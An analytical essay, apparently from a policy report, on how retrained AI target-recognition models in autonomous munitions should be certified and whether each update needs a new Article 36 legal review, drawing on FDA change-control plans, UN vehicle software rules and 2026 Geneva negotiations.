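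The failures are also distributed differently. If 1 per cent of shells are duds, a battery that fires 300 can expect about three, scattered at random, whereas every munition with the same weights makes the same errors. An enemy cannot choose which shell a gunner loads but can choose what the munition's camera sees. A failure rate measured on randomly chosen images is therefore a poor guide to how often the munition will fail on images that an enemy has arranged.

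An authority can make up for part of this by studying how much the runs disagree before it certifies the procedure. If 20 runs give nearly the same answers on lorries with unusual loads, chance in training probably has little effect on those answers. If their error rates on such lorries range from 5 to 40 per cent, the developer has to improve the procedure, or testers have to add those lorries to the acceptance test. Disagreements on unlabelled footage can also point to kinds of vehicle that nobody had listed, but they can't reveal faults that all 20 runs share.

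A developer could also rerun a certified training procedure until one set of weights passed the test by luck, so the authority should require a record of every attempt and a test of the chosen weights on new images.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related concern that the draft aviation standard emphasises how developers build a model more than evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants specific evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The earlier results on repeated training support the FAA's position.

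### Military accreditation of models

The US military already has something close to a certificate for a procedure. In August 2024 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models. The programme aimed to set a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable computer vision models are in national security work (DefenseScoop, 2024). NGA (2024) describes the process as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", although the programme's name, Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, suggests that it accredits individual models.

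The agency's analysis often supports targeting (Federal News Network, 2024), and according to MeriTalk, the agency oversees the development of models for Maven, the US military's main computer vision programme. Analysts can recheck an image that a model has labelled, but the munition has no such check. A good assessment of the developer's methods would be useful evidence about the munition, but each new set of weights would still need testing. It is unclear whether a programme keeps its accreditation after it retrains a model.

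### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar choice between improving a model and keeping its approval. In the United States, a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A December 2022 law exempts changes that the agency has approved beforehand in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how this works for devices that use AI. The current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps the plan's three main parts.

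The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. One part describes each intended change, how often it might happen, and whether it will apply to every device or only to those at some hospitals. Another, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together. FDA recommends that the plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. If FDA approves the plan along with the device, its approval letter gives the plan's title and version number.

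The maker can then retrain the model. It tests the result on data withheld from the developers and compares the new version with both the original device and the latest released version, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed. If the new version passes, the maker releases it, updates the device's labelling, tells users what has changed and files the evidence. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause lay outside the plan.

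Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, and a significant one will probably need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August edition includes a flowchart for deciding whether one is needed. If a maker departs from the plan without telling the regulator, the device would generally be illegal to sell, and the government could seize it.

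The agency's invented examples show how narrow a plan can be. In one, the maker of a patient monitor may retrain its model to give fewer false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. The retrained model unexpectedly predicts emergencies before they begin, but the maker needs a new application to advertise this because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, software that examines skin may run on new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but a switch to thermal cameras falls outside the plan. In a third, the maker of ventilator software makes a change listed in its plan, but needs a new application because it has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in the protocol.

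### A change plan for a munition

A plan for the munition might allow the developer to add images of disguised tanks, provided that the new version recognises at least 80 per cent of them and its error rate on civilian vehicles rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points. On 5,000 images, the update tested earlier got 60 civilian vehicles wrong that the old version had got right, and corrected 40 of the old version's errors, so the error rate rose by 0.4 points. The standard error of that figure is √100/5,000, or 0.2 points, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rise could be as large as 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.7 points. The testers have not shown that the rise is within the limit, so the developer could not release the update under the plan.

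If the limit were 1 point, the same update would pass, even though errors on civilian vehicles with unusual loads had risen from 4 to 12 out of 50. An overall limit can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group, so the plan has to name the groups that need their own limits. The FDA asks manufacturers to do this for high-risk groups of patients.

Nobody can list in advance every disguise an enemy might use. If a plan mentions only tyres, it won't help when crews switch to branches, but if it allows retraining for "any new camouflage", the authority has approved changes that it can't assess. The plan could instead define the permitted change by what must stay fixed. It could allow images of any disguise, as long as the classes, camera and region stay the same and the limits on civilian errors still hold. Testers would then collect images of the new disguise under rules that the authority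 had already approved. This would cover branches on tanks but not an enemy who starts moving troops in civilian lorries, because the developer would then be changing which vehicles count as military.

Medical plans also depend on conditions that may not exist in a war. A maker can collect test data that represents the patients a device will serve, and hospitals can later find out whether a diagnosis was right. The munition's surroundings may change within days as the front moves or civilians return, and it destroys its own camera when it strikes, which makes its errors harder to check. A military plan would therefore need to cover only a named region and a short period. It should also lapse automatically if the army moves, civilian traffic changes sharply, or reports from the ground suggest unexpected errors.

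The disclosure rules would also have to change. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes and test methods. An enemy who had such a summary could look for disguises that the tests leave out. Operators still need to know what changed, so the programme office would have to tell them through secret channels.

Medical device makers run most of the tests themselves but answer to an outside agency with legal powers. In a weapons programme, the government buys the weapon, uses it and wants it quickly. Agreeing on pass marks in advance won't achieve much unless testers outside the programme office control the withheld test images and can block a release.

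### Tying an approval to the installed software

An approval is of little use if nobody can tell which weapons it applies to. Car regulators faced this problem when manufacturers began sending software to vehicles already on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which came into force in January 2021, addresses it through type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle rather than each car. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, says the aim is to ensure that the software "is and stays compliant" with that approval.

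The manufacturer must first show the authority that it has a working system for managing updates. According to UL Solutions, a testing company, the system must log hardware and software versions, identify the software that matters for type approval and track how parts depend on each other. The manufacturer then gives that software an identification number, the RXSWIN, where X stands for the regulation. Steering, for example, falls under UN Regulation No. 79, so the steering software has its own number. UL Solutions explains that an inspector can read the number from the vehicle to check whether the installed software matches the approval.

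Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects the existing approval. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update after documenting it. Otherwise, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or apply for a new one, and the number changes. The software company itemis points out that these rules cover updates made by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air. If an update fails partway through, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state.

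One number can cover several software versions, as long as none of the changes between them affects the approval. A manufacturer can often judge whether a change to hand-written steering code affects the approval, but can't do so for a retrained model. A scheme for munitions would therefore need a stricter rule that requires a new number after any change to the weights, converted file, threshold, camera or chip.

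The number can show that software is good enough only if there is also a technical standard to test the software against. Regulation No. 79 contains requirements for steering, and an authority can test a car against them. No comparable international standard sets how reliably a weapon must tell a tank from a lorry carrying a digger, so a weapon's number would only identify its software.

Crews need to be able to read a munition's version number without opening its sealed container, and they need a current list of where each version may be used. Commanders could then find and hold back the affected munitions if the enemy discovers a disguise that defeats one version. But an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition should not be able to read the number, since it would show which disguises are worth trying.

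A UN working paper on the vehicle rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposes that manufacturers should not have to redeclare software versions at every update. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators were still discussing how the numbers should apply to components that have their own approval. Weapons makers would face the same question if one company supplied the recognition model and another built the munition.

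### Four changes under three kinds of certificate

The table applies each kind of certificate to four changes to the munition.

| Change | Exact weights | Training procedure | Changes agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, same data | New certificate | Covered if the new weights pass the test | Covered if the plan lists repeated runs and the weights pass |
| 200 added images of disguised tanks | New certificate | Covered if the procedure allows new data and the weights pass | Covered if the plan allows new disguises and all limits hold |
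| New chip | Still valid if it names only the trained weights, otherwise a new certificate | Covered only if the procedure and test include conversion for that chip | Covered if the chip meets the plan's minimum standard and passes |
| Lowered threshold | Still valid if it names only the trained weights, otherwise a new certificate | Not covered unless the procedure also sets the threshold | Covered within a stated range if civilian errors stay below the limit |

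A certificate has to cover the whole installed package. If it covered only the weights, retraining with a new seed would invalidate it even if the new model were equally good. Changing the threshold would leave it valid, even though that change can put many more civilian vehicles at risk.

The three approaches can also work together. A plan could state which changes the developer may make, a certified procedure could govern how the developer makes them, and each version that passed could receive its own certificate and number. This would add little paperwork, because the developer already has to keep the records and testers have to run the comparison. For the 200 tank images, the authority could agree on the limits before the images existed and certify the new file as soon as it met those limits.

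## When a change calls for a new legal review

A legal review assesses whether a state may lawfully use a weapon. A certificate is not enough to establish this, because it records only that a version of the munition met a technical standard. When the developer retrains the munition's model to recognise tanks covered in tyres, someone has to decide whether the existing review still applies.

### What Article 36 requires

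Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances cannot enter service. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) says that if only some uses would be unlawful, reviewers have to identify them and limit the weapon accordingly. For example, no general rule bans incendiary weapons, but using them against people can cause unnecessary suffering. Buchan concludes that a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures and vehicles with nobody in them.

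More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders rarely learn how a government deals with updates.

Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. A customary rule can bind states that never signed a treaty, if states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. That is hard to show for Article 36, because few states remain outside the protocol to provide independent evidence and many states that have joined apparently don't comply.

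The ICRC also bases reviews on the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36, because it applies before a weapon enters service rather than from when a state starts studying it, and doesn't cover other fields such as human rights law. The difference in timing matters little for a software update, because the question of whether it needs a new review usually comes up just before release.

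### What counts as a new weapon

Article 36 doesn't define "new". An entirely novel weapon needs a review, but guidance differs on modified ones. The ICRC's 2006 guide includes weapons whose function has changed and weapons modified, however slightly, after passing a review. The British defence ministry promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while in service. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, refers to "significant changes".

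Buchan calls for a new review when a change is material, which reviewers have to judge case by case. Software that defends a state's networks needs a new review if it gains the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel does not. The retrained munition falls between these examples. Its purpose is unchanged, like the drone's, but it may now attack different vehicles.

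Reviewers also have to decide whether the model is part of the weapon. Buchan counts sensors and software that are critical to an attack as part of it, so the munition's model clearly qualifies. But an army might also run the same model in a headquarters program that suggests targets to analysts. Buchan regards this program as a means of warfare, which brings it under Article 36 even though people make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the same update might need a legal review for the munition but not for the headquarters program.

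### Narrow and broad reviews

US Army lawyers ask three questions about a weapon, covering unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effect and prohibited categories. These questions come from the US Law of War Manual, according to the Lieber Institute article on the tyre scenario by McKee and Colclough, both Army lawyers.

A changed error rate rarely alters the answers to these questions. The suffering the munition causes depends mainly on its warhead, and prohibited categories such as blinding lasers are not defined by a model's error rate. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. The munition's new version misclassifies 12 of 50 civilian vehicles with unusual loads, compared with 4 for the old version. An army could still direct either version at tanks in a desert with no civilian traffic, so neither is inherently indiscriminate.

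The answer could change if a model were no better than chance. One of the 50 radar networks trained by Rainey and colleagues did about as well as chance on images taken from a steep angle. Even then, lawyers could approve a weapon that used that network for shallow angles only.

A broader review examines whether the weapon's own performance allows the people using it to obey the rules on attacks. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks at military targets. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires them to do everything feasible to reduce that harm. The lawyer Damian Copeland has proposed a "functional approach" of this kind, which examines the tasks the weapon performs in place of a person.

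Commanders and soldiers normally apply these principles at the time of an attack. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires blindly into a wood because the trees rustle. The attack is probably indiscriminate, but probably not if intelligence reports have warned her of an ambush there. The munition selects its target when nobody can make such a judgement, so its error rate becomes part of the legal question.

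Suppose an area contains 40 tanks and 25 civilian lorries with unusual loads. Both versions would recognise 38 of the tanks, but the old version would classify 2 of the lorries as military and the new version would classify 6. If the munition picks its target at random from the vehicles it classifies as military, its chance of attacking a lorry rises from 5 to 14 per cent. The answers to the manual's three questions stay the same, but a lawyer who had approved the old version for this area might not approve the new one.

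The two kinds of review overlap in practice. If a weapon passes the three questions, US military lawyers also consider how the armed forces plan to use it and whether to recommend restrictions or training. Buchan describes an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in rougher conditions. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. An update that made the vehicle less accurate at low speed would make the checklist less reliable, even if the weapon still passed all three questions.

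### Rules on when to review again

The Pentagon's general directive on the law of war requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under the US Army's rule, the original legal opinion no longer applies if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, and Army headquarters must then conduct a new review.

Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to review certain autonomous weapons, separately from the legal review. The 2023 edition requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, the targets or the setting take the weapon outside what those officials approved. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a change to the algorithms, because "algorithm" can mean the design of the neural network, which retraining leaves unchanged, or the calculation that turns an image into an answer, which changes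 with every new set of weights.

A lawyer can often judge from a description of the update whether the intended use has changed. If the munition is meant to attack tanks and the developer adds boats as targets, it has. But nobody knows how an update has changed the weapon's effects until testers have compared the two versions. A lawyer who reads on a form that the developer "added 200 pictures of disguised tanks" could not learn from it that the new version makes three times as many errors on loaded civilian vehicles. If the lawyer decides from the form alone, the rule on effects will in practice cover only the effects that the developer intended.

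The comparison on stored images, which takes only minutes, therefore has to come before the decision on whether to hold a review.

### The Geneva negotiations

Governments have also tried to agree on common wording. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries, has 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been discussing weapons that, like the munition, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those steps.

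Under the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, states "should" review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This suits machine learning better than the Army's rule because it covers changes to which vehicles the munition recognises, even if its intended use stays the same. But the draft doesn't define how large an impact must be to count as significant. For example, eight more errors on loaded civilian vehicles triple the error rate for that group but hardly affect accuracy across 10,000 images.

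Some participants wanted a firmer duty. At a January meeting with observers to the convention, one concern was that developers continuously update AI systems (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026). In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called for the review provisions to become legally binding (*Box IV*, 2026). In August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the existing elements of the draft and add others to any future treaty.

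The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a debate over the word "substantial" on 2 September, during the experts' final session. Britain proposed "material impact", a standard more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. Ukraine called the clause on modifications an important safeguard and opposed merging it with the one on new weapons. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested that reviews of modified weapons should ensure "continued compliance" with all international law, not only humanitarian law.

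The chair adopted "material" throughout the draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. An engineer still can't tell from the new word how many changed answers make an update material. A lawyer might take it to mean any change that could alter the conclusion of the review, but recognising such a change would take both test results and legal judgement.

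That afternoon the United States rejected the clause on modifications and Russia called it redundant, according to the United Nations transcript. Britain pointed out that the clause was badly drafted, because it required a review of whether the modification complied with humanitarian law rather than whether an army could still use the modified weapon lawfully. Brazil recalled that the United States had earlier offered alternative wording, and saw a possible advantage in referring to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can be lawfully used. This wording would suit the munition well, because it would cover an update that made the weapon unsafe to use near farms, but not one that changed many of its answers without affecting where the army could use it.

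The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Two days later, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public. The United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye told the meeting that each state would conduct the legal reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations, and that the text created no new ones. The final report therefore appears to keep the paragraph on legal reviews, but public statements do not make clear whether that paragraph still contains the clause on modifications.

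Austria said the following week that it was disappointed, in remarks recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It complained about deleted paragraphs and fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia saw no need for additional restrictions. The group recommended that the convention's Review Conference, planned for November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus on any future work. The elements leave open whether a future agreement would be legally binding. For now, each state has to decide when an update needs a review, under its existing obligations and its own rules.

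### Four changes to the munition

The table applies three of these rules to four possible changes. The decoys are inflatable tanks, which the developer labels "not military" so that the munition will stop attacking them.

| Change | Army rule | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, same data | Only if tests show substantially different effects | Depends on whether new weights count as a changed algorithm | Only if tests show a significant impact |
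| Added images of decoys | Only if tests show substantially different effects | Depends on whether new weights count as a changed algorithm | Likely if the update works, because it changes target identification |
| New target class | New review if it substantially changes the intended use | New review if the class is outside the approved targets | New review |
| Compressed model | Only if tests show substantially different effects | Unclear, because the design is the same but the arithmetic is less precise | Only if tests show a significant impact |

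Only the new target class is easy to judge before testing. Suppose the enemy starts moving troops in civilian lorries, and the developer trains the munition to attack lorries that carry soldiers. Unlike a tank, which is a military target by nature, a lorry becomes one only through its use. The munition might have to distinguish soldiers under a canvas cover from farm workers. Even if the model did well on its test images, lawyers would need to consider whether camera evidence could ever be good enough for that. The ICRC wants a future treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would apparently rule out this update.

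A large change in behaviour may have little legal importance, as with the decoy images. If the new version correctly ignores thousands of inflatable tanks, its target identification has changed significantly, but it poses no greater danger to civilians. If it also starts to ignore some real tanks, that is mainly a military problem. But the same retraining could change how the model classifies civilian lorries, so lawyers would still want to see a comparison of how the old and new versions classify them.

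People are most likely to overlook retraining with a new seed and compressing the model, because the developer doesn't intend either change to alter the weapon's behaviour. A sensible rule would be to show the lawyers a comparison of the old and new versions after every change to the weights or the converted file, and to hold a full review only if the comparison raises a legal question.

### Whether a new training run makes a new weapon

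There is an argument for going further and requiring a new review for every model:

1. Before approving a weapon that chooses its own targets, reviewers need evidence of how well it distinguishes military targets from everything else.
2. That evidence comes from tests of one particular model.
3. A new training run produces a different model, which may make different errors.
4. The old evidence therefore doesn't show how well the new model performs.
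5. A state that fields the new model on the old evidence has not determined whether it can use the weapon lawfully.

The answers to the manual's three questions depend mostly on the warhead and the general design, so a lawyer who considers only those questions would reject the starting premise. But a lawyer who also sets conditions on the weapon's use has to accept it, because those conditions depend on how the weapon performs.

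Experiments support the claim that a new training run can produce different errors. The four radar models that Rainey and colleagues examined in detail had similar scores on simulated images but very different ones at a steep angle, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. Buchan warns that a system's compliance may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why it passes its tests.

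The argument shows that someone must collect new evidence, but not that lawyers must repeat the whole review. If tests show that the new model performs as well as the old one in every respect the lawyers relied on, their reasons for approving the weapon still hold.

The opposing view is that a legal review covers a type of weapon. An army reviews a type of shell once and doesn't repeat the review for each new batch. On this view, retraining similarly produces another model of the same design, for the same purpose and the same targets, and checking its quality is a job for engineers. This view also has a practical advantage. If lawyers had to review a new version every week and almost never found a new legal question, they might start to approve updates without reading the evidence.

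Treating all the models as one type works if they behave alike in the ways that matter legally. Jordan found that well-trained models differ very little in average accuracy under familiar conditions, but the radar models did not behave alike at steep angles. A lawyer might approve the best of them for use at those angles but would have to reject the worst, although the same procedure produced both.

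The idea of a type can still be useful if its definition includes performance. A type of rifle has to meet a standard of accuracy, and a batch that scattered its shots too widely would fail inspection even if the factory had followed the drawings exactly. A legal approval could likewise cover every version of the munition that stays within stated error limits.

### Lawyers set conditions and engineers renew the evidence

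Under this middle course, lawyers would review the munition once in full and write down the performance requirements their approval depends on. Engineers would test each new version against those requirements. The lawyers would review the munition again if a version failed, if the test revealed a new kind of error, or if the army wanted to use it in another place or against other targets.

For example, the approval might cover a region where civilian lorries with unusual loads are rare, provided that the munition classifies fewer than 15 per cent of them as military. To pass a test with 300 independent images of such lorries at 95 per cent confidence, a version could misclassify at most 34. An old version with a true error rate of 8 per cent would make about 24 errors and probably pass, while a new version with a rate of 24 per cent would make about 72 and fail. The programme office would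 then have to improve the model or ask the lawyers whether stricter limits on its use would be enough.

This arrangement fits Article 36 fairly well. Buchan accepts that the final review before a weapon enters service can be shorter if reviewers have already found the weapon lawful during development. He also expects reviewers to attach conditions, which military staff can write into operating procedures or rules of engagement. Regulators already use a similar arrangement for medical devices, approving changes in advance.

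The limits are hard to choose because international humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate, and the acceptable rate depends on how many civilians are nearby, how valuable the target is and what other weapons are available. Lawyers may be reluctant to put a figure in writing, but if they don't, engineers will in effect make the legal decision when they choose a pass mark for the test.

The written conditions can also miss a type of error. If nobody thinks to set a limit for lorries carrying tracked diggers, a version that attacks them could meet every condition. Testers should therefore send the lawyers examples of unexpected new errors as well as the scores. The testers also need to be independent of the programme office, because a pass would allow the new version to be released without another legal review.

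### Weapons that learn in the field

Much of the legal writing on machine learning concerns weapons that continue to learn after they enter service. Buchan describes the worry that such a weapon might acquire unlawful behaviour that no earlier test could have revealed. He cites writers who call these technologies "unpredictable by design". Two copies of a weapon could also develop different weights because they have learned from different data, so testing one would not show how the other behaves.

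Buchan names Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, along with the Australian government, as supporters of reviews throughout a weapon's life. He disagrees and thinks only a material change requires a new review. His position is easier to defend for the munition than for a weapon that learns in use. The munition's weights stay frozen between releases, so reviewers know when its software has changed and can examine a fixed version. If a weapon keeps changing its own weights, someone has to monitor it constantly to notice when a change becomes material.

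An approval can also go out of date even if the model's weights don't change, for example if farmers return to the area. Buchan adds that a state must carry out a new review if its legal obligations change, such as when it joins a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The December 2025 draft from Geneva calls on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That limit might stop the munition from expanding its search area or adding a new kind of target. It is less clear whether it would stop small changes to the weights, which could also affect which vehicles the munition attacks.

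### Proposals for faster reviews

McKee and Colclough want to change the US Army's legal review process because troops may need to update a weapon within hours when the enemy changes its disguises. They argue that sending every review to one headquarters office creates a "single point of failure". Their main example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides constantly adapt their weapons to each other's innovations.

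Under one proposal, lawyers attached to individual units could carry out preliminary reviews and send them up the legal chain for final approval as the weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft a review while the unit was still experimenting with a weapon, and headquarters would complete it after the purchase. During combat operations, more junior offices could receive greater authority to approve weapons.

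Another proposal would have headquarters review the basic weapon, while commanders and their legal staff in the theatre of war review later modifications. McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define a substantial modification more precisely, and to consider at what point retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review. They don't say what that point should be.

Finally, they suggest a streamlined board at headquarters that could give urgent cases priority, using AI to help sort the requests. This could shorten the queue, but the sorting should use test results. A program given only the developer's descriptions would probably assign low priority to a change described as "same data, new seed", even if the new model made many more errors on civilian lorries.

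Reviews outside headquarters have some legal support. Article 36 doesn't specify who must carry out a review, and most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review of a cyber weapon. Buchan agrees that commanders can conduct reviews with legal advice, but doubts that they will always have the expertise AI requires. They may not understand the technology or be able to reach the engineers who do, and they may not know enough about other relevant fields, such as human rights law.

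If the decision moves closer to the front, the lawyer making it still needs test evidence. A brigade's lawyer who receives a retrained model in the afternoon can't collect and label thousands of pictures by evening, so the lawyer needs independent testers to provide a comparison of the old and new versions, with examples of the vehicles that the new one gets wrong. With that information, a lawyer in the theatre may be better placed than headquarters to decide where troops can use the update. For example, local staff can find out whether farmers are moving diggers on lorries that week, and the lawyer can restrict the new version to areas without such traffic.

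Delegation also makes it easier for small changes to accumulate unnoticed across several offices, so each reviewer should see how the new version differs from both the last fully reviewed version and the latest release. If two theatres approve different changes, headquarters needs a record of both, so that munitions moved between theatres don't arrive with software that the receiving theatre's lawyers have never assessed.
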